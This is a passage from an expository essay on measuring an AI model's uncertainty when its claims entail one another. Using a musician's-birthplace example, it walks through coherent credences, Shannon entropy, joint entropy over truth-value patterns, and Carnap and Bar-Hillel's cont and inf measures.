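# Measuring an AI system's uncertainty over propositions that entail one another

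## The problem and an example to test measures on

Uncertainty quantification, a part of statistics and machine learning, measures how unsure a system is. For a language model, such a measure can help users decide whether to trust an answer and help developers decide when the model should not give one. The best-known measure, Shannon entropy, requires a list of alternatives of which exactly one is true. The claims a model makes rarely form such a list. For example, "she was born in Kyiv" entails "she was born in Ukraine", so a model that accepts both claims holds one view at two levels of detail.

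Philosophers of logic faced this difficulty with sentences long before language models existed. In 1952, Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed measures of how much information a sentence contains, and machine-learning researchers have recently built measures for language models' answers. Both groups use the same few concepts, which one small example is enough to explain.

### Where was the musician born?

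Suppose someone asks a model where a certain musician was born, and the model leaves four cities open: Kyiv, Odesa and Lviv, all in Ukraine, and Warsaw, in Poland. Each city stands for a possibility, which is one complete way things could be, distinguished only by what matters to the question. Ignoring other differences keeps the number of possibilities small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes a woman who wonders who will be the next mayor of Vienna. Her possibilities differ in who wins, and she does not need an extra one for a left-handed winner. *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (Carnap and Bar-Hillel, 1952) uses a census of three inhabitants that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Each inhabitant can be one of four kinds, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possibilities.

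A proposition is what a claim says, treated as the set of possibilities in which it is true. In the census, "the first inhabitant is female" is true in 32 of the 64 possibilities, and "the first is a young man and the second a young woman" is true in only 4. In the birthplace example, "Ukraine" (short for "the musician was born in Ukraine") is the set of Kyiv, Odesa and Lviv. Each of the four cities is either in a set or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 propositions. The tautology is the proposition that contains every possibility, so it is true whatever happens. "Europe" expresses it here because the model leaves open only European cities, though geography rather than logic makes it true. The contradiction is the proposition that contains no possibilities, and can be stated as "Kyiv, and not in Ukraine".

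One claim entails another when every possibility in which the first is true is one in which the second is true. "Kyiv" entails "Ukraine", and of the two "Kyiv" is the more specific claim and "Ukraine" the coarser one. If the entailment runs both ways, the claims are equivalent: they pick out the same set, as "Ukraine" and "not Warsaw" do here. So do "Warsaw" and "Poland", but only because the model has no second Polish city in play. The contradiction entails everything, since there is no possibility in which it is true and some other claim false. With an arrow for "entails" and the model's probabilities in brackets, the main entailments are these:

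```
contradiction (0) → Kyiv (0.5)   → Kyiv or Odesa (0.8) → Ukraine (0.9) → tautology (1)
contradiction (0) → Odesa (0.3)  → Kyiv or Odesa (0.8) → Ukraine (0.9) → tautology (1)
contradiction (0) → Lviv (0.1)   → Ukraine (0.9) → tautology (1)
contradiction (0) → Warsaw (0.1) → tautology (1)
```

### Why credence must not fall along an arrow

The bracketed numbers are credences, the probabilities that an agent or a model gives to propositions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Michael Titelbaum's chapter in Pettigrew and Weisberg's *The Open Handbook of Formal Epistemology* (2019) gives the three axioms that philosophers most widely accept as norms for credences. No credence is negative. A tautology has credence 1. When two claims exclude each other, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences. Credences that obey these axioms are called coherent.

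The example starts with credences of 0.5 in Kyiv, 0.3 in Odesa, and 0.1 each in Lviv and Warsaw. By the third axiom, the credence in "Kyiv or Odesa" is 0.8 and the credence in "Ukraine" is 0.9. The four cities form a partition, a list of alternatives of which exactly one is true, and credences over a partition sum to 1. "Ukraine" and "Poland" form a coarser partition of the same possibilities, with credences 0.9 and 0.1.

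It follows that credence cannot drop on the way from a claim to a claim it entails. Suppose A entails B. Then B is true either together with A or without it, and these two cases exclude each other, so

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) ≥ P(A).

The probability of "Ukraine" is 0.9, which is the sum of 0.5 for "Kyiv" and 0.4 for Odesa and Lviv together. The 0.4 could have been zero, but it could not have been negative if the model's probabilities were coherent.

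There is also a betting argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) draws on it to define a language model's confidence, treating a credence as the fair price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the claim is true. Suppose an agent prices the "Kyiv" ticket at 50 cents and the "Ukraine" ticket at only 40. A bookmaker can sell the agent the Kyiv ticket and buy the Ukraine ticket from it, gaining 10 cents. If the birthplace is Kyiv, the two payouts cancel, and if it is Warsaw, neither ticket pays. If it is Odesa or Lviv, the agent owes another dollar, so it loses money in every case.

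People still break the rule, which Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call the simplest and most fundamental qualitative law of probability. They gave students a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had been deeply concerned with social justice, and asked them to rank statements about her by probability. On average, the students ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", even though the first entails the second. Doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses in probability did the same.

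### What goes wrong when the claims overlap

Suppose a developer now asks the same model about three claims, "Kyiv", "Ukraine" and "Warsaw", and it reports credences of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. Each credence is acceptable, and they sum to 1.5.

The sum exceeds 1 because Kyiv makes two claims on the list true, so its 0.5 is counted twice, while the credence in each other city is counted once. The total of 1.5 is the number of true claims the model should expect to find on the list, which has little to do with how unsure it is. Adding "Europe" raises the sum to 2.5, and adding "Poland" as well raises it to 2.6, even though the model's credences over the four cities have not changed. For any two claims, the probability axioms correct the double counting by subtracting the overlap: the credence in "Kyiv or Ukraine" is 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.9. But this is only the credence in one combined claim, not a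 measure of how unsure the model is.

The developer could avoid this difficulty by asking only about the four cities, and that works whenever someone has listed the possibilities beforehand. A model that answers in free text has no such list, and its answers to a single question often differ in their level of detail. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, give the example of "in the 1920s", which entails "in the early 20th century". They put the questions from four datasets to eight models, drew several answers to each question, and counted how often at least one answer entailed another but was not entailed by it. Averaged over the models, this happened for 64 percent of questions in the dataset where it was rarest and 93 percent in the dataset where it was most common. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and a classifier judged which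 answers entailed which, so the figures include its mistakes. Even with a generous allowance for those mistakes, a measure will regularly be applied to nested answers.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"How uncertain is it?" can be a question about the model, a claim, or what to say. Much confusion comes from answering one of these questions with a number meant for another.

The model's uncertainty depends on how its credence is spread over all the possibilities. A second model that gives Kyiv 0.5 and Odesa 0.5 has the same credence in "Kyiv" as the model in the example, but it leaves only two cities possible instead of four.

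How informative a claim is depends on which possibilities it rules out. "Kyiv" and "not Kyiv" both have credence 0.5 in the example, but "Kyiv" rules out three cities and "not Kyiv" rules out one. Informativeness doesn't depend on truth either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) gives the example of a caterer preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. "Between 100 and 200 guests" is true and "201 guests" is false, but the false claim is more informative and more useful to the caterer.

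How good a claim is to assert depends on how probable it is, how specific it is, and what the listener wants to know. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, give a case much like the birthplace one. Latif will choose among four law schools, and the credences are 38 percent for Yale, 30 for Harvard, 20 for Stanford and 12 for NYU. "Yale" is a natural guess about where he will go, while "not Yale" is a strange one, although it is far more probable, at 62 percent. "Yale or Harvard" sounds fine at 68 percent, but "Yale, Stanford or NYU" sounds odd at 70. So the more probable answer is not always better. Nor is the more specific one, since "Yale, and it's cold in London today" is more specific than "Yale" but a worse guess. And if somebody asks instead whether Latif will go to Yale or not, "not Yale" becomes the natural reply, even though the credences are the same.

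Dorst and Mandelkern think this explains why students misjudged Linda. In their view, the students were rating the statements as guesses, and "bank teller and feminist" may well be a better guess than "bank teller" even though it cannot be more probable. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the error to resemblance, because the longer statement sounds more like Linda. Whichever explanation is right, anyone measuring a language model's uncertainty can make the same mistake. If a model answers "Kyiv" once and "Ukraine" the next time, its answers differ in how specific they are, but a measure that treats all variation as doubt will classify the model as unsure.

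### The tests

The measures proposed since 1952 answer different questions among these three, so no single formula could be right for all of them. One can still hold any measure to five requirements, several of which go back to those that Carnap and Bar-Hillel set out before they defined any measure.

1. Equivalent claims should get the same value. "Ukraine" and "not Warsaw" are one proposition in two wordings, and a number that differs between them measures the wording. With free text the hard part is to decide what counts as equivalent. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* describes a trial of this on 1,000 pairs of correct answers, each made of the shortest and the longest that a model gave to one question, such as "Charles Darwin" and a full sentence which adds that he published *The Origin of Species* in 1859.

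The classifier that this 2026 paper examines gave such pairs an average entailment score of only 0.291 out of 1, because the longer answer does not follow from the shorter. That low score is reasonable under the definition of entailment. The two answers are equivalent only as answers to the question of who wrote the book, so the test makes sense only once the question is fixed.

2. Values should follow entailment in a sensible order. For credence, that means never falling from a claim to a claim it entails. For how much a claim says, the order turns round: Carnap and Bar-Hillel require that a claim carry at least as much information as anything it entails, so "Kyiv" may not score below "Ukraine". For how good a claim is to assert, neither order will do. A measure that always preferred the specific claim would recommend "Kyiv" over "Ukraine" at any credence, however low, and one that always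 preferred the coarse claim would end up recommending "Europe".

3. A redundant claim should change nothing. A claim is redundant when the claims already on the list settle, in every possibility, whether it is true. "Europe" is redundant on any list in the example, and "Poland" is redundant once "Warsaw" is there. "Odesa" is not redundant on the list "Kyiv", "Ukraine", "Warsaw", because it separates Odesa from Lviv, which the other three do not. The sum of credences fails this test. The counterpart for a single statement is that "Kyiv, in Ukraine" should say exactly as much as "Kyiv".

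4. The tautology and the contradiction should get sensible values. For credence these are 1 and 0. A tautology rules nothing out, so the amount it says should be zero. The contradiction is harder, since it entails every claim, and a measure of how much is said that passes the test of order must therefore give it the highest value there is.

5. Someone should be able to compute the measure from a model's answers. The example simply stipulates its credences, and no real model displays them. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish three ways in which researchers try to get at them: ask the model to state its confidence, put the question many times and count the answers, or read off the probability that the model gives to the word "True" after a claim. They consider it plausible but unproven that language models have credences, and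 a live possibility that none of the three methods tracks them. Matta and colleagues likewise treat the equation of answer frequencies with credences as an assumption. Their definition also supposes that exactly one group of equivalent answers is correct in each possibility, which fails as soon as "Kyiv" and "Ukraine" can both be correct. Suppose the model answers "Kyiv" four times out of ten, "Ukraine" five times and "Warsaw" once. The frequencies sum to 1, but 0.5 is not the credence in "Ukraine", because the four answers "Kyiv" support it too and bring it to 0.9. The credence in "Kyiv" could then be anything from 0.4 to 0.9, depending on how the five answers "Ukraine" divide among three cities that they do not name.

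## Shannon entropy applied to overlapping claims

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, introduced his entropy in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He was working out how much capacity a telegraph or telephone line needs, which depends on how hard it is to predict the messages that people send over it. If the possible messages have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, their entropy is

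H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ).

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. The formula averages minus the log of the probability, a quantity that grows as a message becomes less probable. (Carnap and Bar-Hillel's inf is the same quantity, computed from a probability that the structure of a language fixes before any evidence.) In the birthplace example it is 1 for Kyiv, 1.74 for Odesa, and 3.32 each for Lviv and Warsaw, so the entropy of the four cities is

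0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.69 bits.

If the only question is the country, and Ukraine has probability 0.9 and Poland 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits. Entropy is zero when one alternative has probability 1 and highest when all alternatives are equally probable. For four cities, the maximum is 2 bits.

A guessing game shows what these numbers mean in practice. A player must identify the city by asking yes-or-no questions, and each city comes up as often as the model's credences suggest. The player asks "Kyiv?", then "Odesa?", then "Lviv?". This takes one question in 50% of games, two in 30% and three in 20%, so the average is 1.7 questions. Shannon proved that no scheme can average fewer questions than the entropy, and that the average per city can get arbitrarily close to the entropy when a scheme identifies many cities together.

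### Shannon's requirements, and what he left out

Shannon set three requirements for any measure of uncertainty. It should change smoothly as the probabilities change. When all the alternatives are equally probable, it should increase with their number. If someone splits a choice into two steps, the uncertainty of the whole choice should equal the uncertainty of the first step plus the average uncertainty of the second.

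The birthplace example shows how the splitting requirement works. Learning the country resolves 0.47 bits. If the country is Ukraine, the credences in Kyiv, Odesa and Lviv become 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, which leaves 1.35 bits. If it is Poland, no uncertainty remains. Since Ukraine has credence 0.9, the second step contributes 0.9 × 1.35 = 1.22 bits on average, and 0.47 + 1.22 gives the same 1.69 bits as the four cities taken together. *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss* (2011) gives the requirement's usual name, the grouping rule, and describes Faddeev's later derivation of entropy, which also relies on it.

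Shannon proved that only his formula meets all three requirements, apart from the choice of unit. But he wrote that his theory did not need this proof and that the real justification of the definition lay in its implications. Those implications concern the coding of messages, where a sender picks exactly one message from a list. They do not justify applying the formula to a list on which several items can be true together.

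Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory, writing that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". Warren Weaver, in his introduction to the theory, added that a message full of meaning and one that is pure nonsense can be equivalent in information. Robert Fano, a colleague of Shannon's at MIT, thought the name "information theory" had misled people. Delsol, Rioul and colleagues (2023), in *An information theoretic condition for perfect reconstruction*, quote him as saying that the theory is "about the transmission of information, not the information".

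The Shannon entropy formula takes in only probabilities, so its result cannot reflect the fact that "Kyiv" entails "Ukraine". Whoever applies it has to build the entailments into the list of alternatives beforehand, a step that two common shortcuts skip.

### Rescaling the credences, and adding up the doubts

The claims "Kyiv", "Ukraine" and "Warsaw" have credences of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, which sum to 1.5 because the first two claims overlap. Dividing each credence by 1.5 makes them sum to 1 but doesn't remove the overlap. The results are 0.33, 0.60 and 0.07, and their Shannon entropy is 1.23 bits.

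The rescaled numbers are no longer the model's credences in anything. "Ukraine" and "Warsaw" together cover every possibility, but their rescaled values sum to only 0.67. If the developer adds "Europe", of which the model is certain, the entropy rises to 1.71 bits. The formula even gives a positive entropy for a model that is certain of Kyiv and so has no doubt about any of the three claims. Rescaling turns its credences of 1, 1 and 0 into 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which have an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss.

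The other shortcut treats each claim and its negation as a separate partition and adds up the partitions' entropies. A claim's yes-or-no entropy is the entropy of its partition. This is 1 bit for "Kyiv" and 0.47 bits each for "Ukraine" and "Warsaw", so the sum is 1.94 bits.

Summing the entropies of the separate claims is a more reasonable mistake. The sum is correctly zero for a model that is certain of Kyiv, and "Europe" adds nothing to it. But the sum here is 1.94 bits, more than the 1.69 bits for the four cities. That can't be right, because anyone who knows the city knows whether each of the three claims is true. The sum is too high because "Ukraine or not" and "Warsaw or not" are the same question in this example, so the sum counts its 0.47 bits twice. Adding "Poland" would count them a third time. Shannon showed that the uncertainty about several things together is never more than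 the sum of the separate uncertainties, and equals it only when the things are independent. Claims that entail one another are far from independent, so the sum gives only an upper limit on their joint uncertainty.

### Why yes-or-no entropy does not follow entailment

Yes-or-no entropy also fails as a score for single claims. In this table each claim entails the one below it:

| Claim | Credence | Yes-or-no entropy (bits) | Minus log of credence (bits) |
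|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| Warsaw or Lviv | 0.2 | 0.72 | 2.32 |
| Warsaw, Lviv or Odesa | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Europe | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Credence rises down the table, so minus its log falls. Minus the log of credence is never higher for a claim than for another claim that entails it. Yes-or-no entropy rises and then falls, because it is highest at a credence of 0.5. It is the same for a claim and its negation, so "Warsaw" and "Ukraine" both get 0.47 although the model's credence is close to 0 for "Warsaw" and close to 1 for "Ukraine".

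Entropy applies to questions rather than claims, because only a partition of the possibilities has an entropy. The claim "Warsaw" is just one set of possibilities, while the question "Warsaw or not?" partitions them all. Groenendijk and Stokhof's linguistic analysis, which *Questions and Relevance* discusses, also treats a question as a partition. On this analysis, one question entails another when its partition is at least as fine. "Which city?" entails "which country?" because anyone who can answer the first can answer the second.

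Entropy does respect that order. Malacaria (2011), in *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow*, studies how much secret data a computer program leaks, and represents what an attacker can observe as a partition of the secret's possible values. He proves that one partition is at least as fine as another exactly when its entropy is at least as high under every assignment of probabilities. "Warsaw or not?" and "Warsaw or Lviv, or not?" are not ordered, because only the first separates Warsaw from Lviv and only the second separates Lviv from the remaining cities. Either question can therefore have the higher entropy. Their entropies are 0.47 and 0.72 bits with the example's credences, but 1 bit and zero for a model that gives Warsaw and Lviv 0.5 each.

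### Listing the patterns of truth values

Measuring the uncertainty about several claims at once requires a single partition of the possibilities that settles whether each one is true. *Probabilistic Logic* (Nilsson, 1986) describes how to build this partition by grouping possibilities according to which of the claims are true in them. Nilsson wanted the expert systems of the time to be able to reason with uncertain sentences.

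Three claims have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns of true and false. Nilsson finds the consistent ones with a tree. It branches on whether "Kyiv" is true, then on whether "Ukraine" is true, then on "Warsaw", and he closes off a branch as soon as it contains an inconsistency. Two of the eight patterns make "Kyiv" true and "Ukraine" false, and two others make "Ukraine" and "Warsaw" both true, so logic and geography exclude them. One more makes all three claims false, and the model leaves no such city open. Three patterns survive:

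| Kyiv | Ukraine | Warsaw | Cities | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | Kyiv | 0.5 |
| false | true | false | Odesa, Lviv | 0.4 |
| false | false | true | Warsaw | 0.1 |

In any possibility each claim is either true or false, so exactly one pattern holds, and the patterns form a partition however much the claims overlap. Shannon's formula now applies without any adjustment:

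0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.36 bits.

This number is called the joint entropy of the claims because each claim is treated as a variable that is either true or false. *Some Extensions of Probabilistic Logic* (2013) states that Nilsson's pattern probabilities are the joint probabilities of these variables, so ordinary probability theory already contains his logic. The joint entropy is about a third of a bit lower than the entropy of the four cities. The difference is the model's uncertainty between Odesa and Lviv, which none of the three claims distinguishes.

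Shannon's chain rule provides a check. For any two variables X and Y,

H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y given X),

where the last term is the entropy that Y still has, on average, once X is known. Take the country first, at 0.47 bits. Given Ukraine, the credence in "Kyiv" is 5/9, and whether it is true has an entropy of 0.99 bits. Given Poland, there is no doubt left. The average is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89 bits, and 0.47 + 0.89 = 1.36. The order makes no difference. "Kyiv or not?" has 1 bit, and if the answer is no, as it is half the time, the credence in "Ukraine" is 0.8 and 0.72 bits remain. That gives 1 + 0.36 = 1.36 again.

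The chain rule also explains why the yes-or-no entropies sum to 0.58 bits more than the joint entropy. "Warsaw" accounts for 0.47 of those bits, since the answer about Ukraine already determines whether it is true. The other 0.11 arise because knowing the country reduces the uncertainty about "Kyiv" from 1 bit to 0.89.

The answers to "Kyiv or not?" and "Ukraine or not?" share 0.11 bits, but no claim that distinguishes Kyiv, Odesa and Warsaw is settled by each answer on its own. Kyiv and Odesa get the same answer to the question about Ukraine, and Odesa and Warsaw get the same answer to the question about Kyiv, so any claim that each answer settles must have the same truth value for all three cities. *What can (partition) logic contribute to information theory?* (2016) describes the usual diagram of overlapping circles as a convenient mnemonic, because Shannon entropy is not in general the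 size of any set. A developer therefore cannot correct the sum by subtracting the entropy of a shared claim, and needs the patterns of answers instead.

Malacaria reports a result by Nakamura that helps justify applying the formula for messages to patterns of claims, because the result concerns partitions directly. Nakamura considers continuous functions of the cells' probabilities that ignore the order of the cells and any cell with probability zero, and that never fall when a partition becomes finer. He also requires a weak version of the rule against counting things twice, and that the values of independent partitions add up. Shannon entropy is the only such function, up to the choice of unit.

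### When an extra claim adds nothing

A redundant claim should leave a measure unchanged, and joint entropy meets this requirement. Suppose the claims on a list have patterns with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and that each pattern settles whether some further claim is true. Then every old pattern continues in exactly one way when the further claim joins the list. The number of patterns stays the same, their probabilities stay the same, and so does the entropy. In the terms of the chain rule,

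H(list, new claim) = H(list) + H(new claim given list) = H(list) + 0.

"Poland", "Europe" and "Kyiv or Warsaw" therefore add nothing to the 1.36 bits. Replacing "Ukraine" with "not Warsaw" also changes nothing, because it only relabels the patterns. Delsol and colleagues prove the general version within a theory that Shannon published in 1953. Shannon defined information itself, rather than its amount, by treating two variables as the same information whenever each determines the other. If Y determines X, then the pair of X and Y is the same information as Y alone.

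The proof requires the list to settle the new claim in every pattern, and entailment by one claim on the list does not guarantee that. "Kyiv" entails "Ukraine", but adding "Ukraine" to a list that contains only "Kyiv" raises the entropy from 1 bit to 1.36. If the birthplace is not Kyiv, it could still be elsewhere in Ukraine or in another country, such as in Warsaw. Asserting both claims says no more than asserting "Kyiv", but whether Kyiv is the birthplace and whether the birthplace is in Ukraine are different questions. If the model were already certain of Kyiv, "Ukraine" would add no entropy.

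### What the construction costs

The number of patterns can grow very fast. *Probabilistic inferences from conjoined to iterated conditionals* (2017) calls claims logically independent when all 2ⁿ patterns of n claims are possible. Twenty such claims have more than a million patterns, and a model can make twenty claims in a few paragraphs. Entailment removes patterns. If A entails B, three of the four patterns for A and B remain. When any two claims on a list are either nested or incompatible, as places in a gazetteer usually are, the most specific true claim fixes the whole pattern, and n claims have at most n + 1 patterns. The large numbers come from combining topics, such as where the musician was born, who taught her and which prizes she won. If the model's credences about separate topics are independent, the developer can compute each topic's entropy and add them.

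Another drawback is that joint entropy requires a credence for each pattern. In the example, the credences in "Kyiv", "Ukraine" and "Warsaw" determine these, but Nilsson points out that the known credences usually only set limits on them. Suppose a developer knows only that the model gives 0.8 to "Kyiv or Odesa" and 0.6 to "Kyiv or Lviv". Each of the four cities is then a separate pattern, the credence in Kyiv can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and the joint entropy can be anything from 1.37 to 1.69 bits. Nilsson suggests choosing the probabilities with the highest entropy, which here puts Kyiv at 0.48, because this adds the fewest assumptions to what is given. That is a reasonable default for drawing inferences, but an awkward one for measuring uncertainty, because the result is always the highest uncertainty that the known credences allow.

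The credences must also be coherent. If a model assigned 0.5 to "Kyiv" and 0.4 to "Ukraine", as a real one may well do, the pattern "Ukraine but not Kyiv" would need a probability of −0.1, for which entropy is undefined. Nilsson proposes moving such credences to a nearby consistent set, possibly adjusting some claims more than others. The entropy can then be computed, but it partly reflects how the credences were adjusted.

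Even checking whether the credences are coherent can be hard. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) gives a small example in which A has probability 0.8, B has probability 0.3, and "if A then B" therefore cannot have probability 0.6. The conditional is true only when A is false, which has probability 0.2, or when A and B are both true, which has probability at most 0.3, so its probability is at most 0.5. The paper proves that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every long list of claims quickly. The proof uses only claims with probability one third and pairs of claims that exclude each other. The paper also gives fast methods for some special cases, including lists whose claims are linked in pairs without forming a loop.

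Finally, the result depends on which distinctions the developer draws. The same model has 0.47 bits of uncertainty over the countries, 1.36 over the three claims and 1.69 over the cities. If the developer also asked which bank of the Dnipro the musician was born on, and the model split its credence in Kyiv evenly between the two, the total would rise to 2.19 bits. None of these figures is the model's real uncertainty, and comparing two models makes sense only over the same partition.

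Entropy over a fine partition can also include uncertainty that is irrelevant to answering the question. *Questions and Relevance* raises a difficulty for the partition analysis with the question "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?", which may have several right answers. Suppose a model is certain that the kiosk sells one and gives a probability of 0.5 that the station shop does. The joint entropy of the two claims is 1 bit, but the model can answer "the kiosk" with no risk of being wrong.

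Shannon extended his formula to continuous quantities, such as dates, by replacing the sum with an integral over a probability density. He noted that the result depends on the coordinates, so it changes with the unit of measurement. If a model's credence is spread evenly over the 1920s, the entropy of the birth date is 3.32 bits with time in years, zero in decades, and −3.32 bits in centuries. Differences between two entropies do not depend on the unit, so if the credence narrows evenly to the first half of the decade, the entropy drops by 1 bit on all three scales.

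## Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures of content

Shannon entropy applies to questions, so it cannot show that the claim "Kyiv" has more content than the claim "Ukraine". A measure for single claims can start from what each claim rules out. Popper (1959) wrote in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, that "the more a statement forbids, the more it says about the world of experience".

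Popper identified the content of a theory with its potential falsifiers, the possible observations that would contradict it. On his account, a theory asserts that all of these are false and asserts nothing about the observations it permits, not even that they are true. "All planets move in circles" has more content than "all planets move in ellipses", because a circle is a special kind of ellipse and the first theory forbids every other kind. "All heavenly bodies move in circles" forbids still more. But "all planets move in circles" and "all heavenly bodies move in ellipses" cannot be ranked this way, because only the first forbids a planet with an elongated elliptical orbit and only the second forbids a comet with a square orbit.

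Carnap and Bar-Hillel built two scales, each of which measures the content of all claims. Popper thought that a single scale for all claims would be arbitrary, because it would rank two claims even when neither entails the other. He did accept that the claims along a chain of entailments could be numbered, from 0 for a tautology to 1 for a contradiction.

### Content as a set of excluded possibilities

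Carnap and Bar-Hillel distinguish the information in a sentence from the amount of that information. Their only requirement for the information itself is that sentence i includes the information in sentence j exactly when i entails j. Since "Kyiv" entails "Ukraine", it must contain all the information in "Ukraine".

More than one definition meets this requirement. For example, the information in a sentence could be the set of all sentences it entails. Carnap and Bar-Hillel chose the set of possibilities the sentence excludes, which they call its content, mainly because this set is easy to measure. The content of "Ukraine" is Warsaw. The content of "Kyiv" is Odesa, Lviv and Warsaw, which includes the content of "Ukraine" as required.

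Carnap and Bar-Hillel's census covers three inhabitants, each male or female and young or old, which gives 64 possibilities. A full description of all three people excludes 63 of them, the most a claim can exclude without contradicting itself. The weakest informative claims exclude only one. For example, "the first is female or old, or the second is male or old, or the third is male or young" is false only if the first is a young man, the second a young woman and the third an old woman.

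The count of 64 depends on sex and age being logically independent, so that every combination is possible. "Born in Kyiv" and "born in Ukraine" are not independent. If a developer entered both as basic properties, the language would include a possibility in which the musician was born in Kyiv but not in Ukraine, and "Kyiv" would no longer entail "Ukraine". Carnap and Bar-Hillel mention this restriction in a footnote and point to Carnap's work on meaning postulates, which are extra rules that exclude such impossible combinations.

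### Two measures, cont and inf

To measure content, Carnap and Bar-Hillel give every possibility a positive weight, its logical probability, and the weights sum to 1. The logical probability m of a claim is the total weight of the possibilities in which it is true. The two measures are

cont = 1 − m and inf = −log₂ m.

So cont is the total weight of the excluded possibilities. If the four cities have equal weights of 0.25, the values are:

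| Claim | Cities excluded | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv | 3 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Kyiv or Odesa | 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Ukraine | 1 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Europe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mathematical truths, such as "17 × 19 = 323", also get zero on both measures. A contradiction gets the highest value on each, 1 on one and infinity on the other. Philosophers have discussed this paradox ever since.

The two measures rank all claims in the same order because inf rises whenever cont does, but their values add up differently. Suppose one source says the musician was born in "Ukraine" and another says "Kyiv or Warsaw". If both are right, the musician was born in Kyiv. The first claim excludes Warsaw and the second excludes Odesa and Lviv, so no city is excluded twice. Their cont values of 0.25 and 0.5 sum to 0.75, the cont of "Kyiv". Their inf values sum to only 1.42 bits, while the inf of "Kyiv" is 2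 bits.

Now suppose the sources say "Kyiv or Odesa" and "Kyiv or Warsaw". Together these also leave only Kyiv. Each claim has an inf of 1 bit, and the sum is the correct 2 bits. The cont values sum to 1, which is too high because both claims exclude Lviv, so the sum counts Lviv twice.

In general, cont adds up exactly when two claims exclude no possibility in common, and inf adds up exactly when they are independent, meaning that the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the rule for cont loosely, as a requirement that the two sentences have no possible worlds in common, when the requirement applies to the worlds they exclude. "Kyiv" and "Warsaw" are never true together, but their cont values sum to 1.5, and no claim can have a cont above 1, so cont does not add up for them.

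Carnap and Bar-Hillel introduced inf because they found it hard to accept that, under cont, each successive independent claim adds less content. Suppose someone learns that the first inhabitant of the census is male, and then that he is young. The first message adds 0.5 to cont and the second only 0.25, although the first does not make the second less informative. A third independent property would add 0.125. They therefore required that the amounts of information in independent claims add up, and gave each basic claim of this kind one unit. A conjunction of n such claims then has n units, while its cont is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ. Solving for n gives log₂(1/(1 − cont)), which they took as the definition of inf for every claim.

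One might hope for a third measure that adds up in both cases, but the birthplace example rules it out. Since "Ukraine" and "Kyiv or Warsaw" exclude different cities, such a measure would have to satisfy

amount(Kyiv) = amount(Ukraine) + amount(Kyiv or Warsaw).

Since "Kyiv or Odesa" and "Kyiv or Warsaw" are independent, it would also have to satisfy

amount(Kyiv) = amount(Kyiv or Odesa) + amount(Kyiv or Warsaw).

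"Ukraine" and "Kyiv or Odesa" would then have the same amount. But "Kyiv or Odesa" is equivalent to "Ukraine" and "not Lviv" together. These two also exclude different cities, so their amounts must add up to the amount for "Kyiv or Odesa". That leaves zero for "not Lviv", although it excludes a city. Carnap and Bar-Hillel concluded that people's intuitions about the amount of information are inconsistent, and that the phrase "amount of information" covers at least two concepts.

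If someone rules out Warsaw, then Lviv, then Odesa, each exclusion adds 0.25 to cont. The same exclusions add 0.42, 0.58 and 1 bit to inf, because removing one of two remaining cities narrows the search more than removing one of four. In the census, excluding the first possibility adds 0.02 bits to inf, and excluding the sixty-third adds 1 bit.

For the same reason, two claims can have a far higher inf together than separately. Carnap and Bar-Hillel imagine 64 equally weighted kinds of thing. One claim puts an object among 32 of them, and another puts it among 32 of which only one is also on the first list. Each claim has an inf of 1 bit, but together they have 6 bits, because adding the second claim narrows the first list to one kind and so completes the description.

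### From content to uncertainty

Before learning an answer, we can ask how informative it will be on average. Carnap and Bar-Hillel give the example of a thermometer marked only "cold", "temperate" and "warm", in a place where most past readings were cold. "Warm" would be the most informative reading but also the least likely, so the average should weight the information from each reading by its probability.

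For inf, this average is the sum of p × (−log₂ p) over the partition, which is Shannon entropy. With the model's credences of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 1.69 bits. The average equals Shannon entropy only if the same probabilities are used inside and outside the logarithm. If a developer computed inf from equal weights and then averaged it using the model's credences, every city would have an inf of 2 bits, so the average would be 2 bits even for a model that was certain of Kyiv.

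Measuring the model's uncertainty therefore means replacing the logical probabilities with the model's credences. The value for a single claim now measures how surprised the model would be to learn that the claim is true. "Kyiv" and "Warsaw" each exclude three cities, but their values computed from the credences are 1 bit and 3.32 bits.

The expected cont is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.64.

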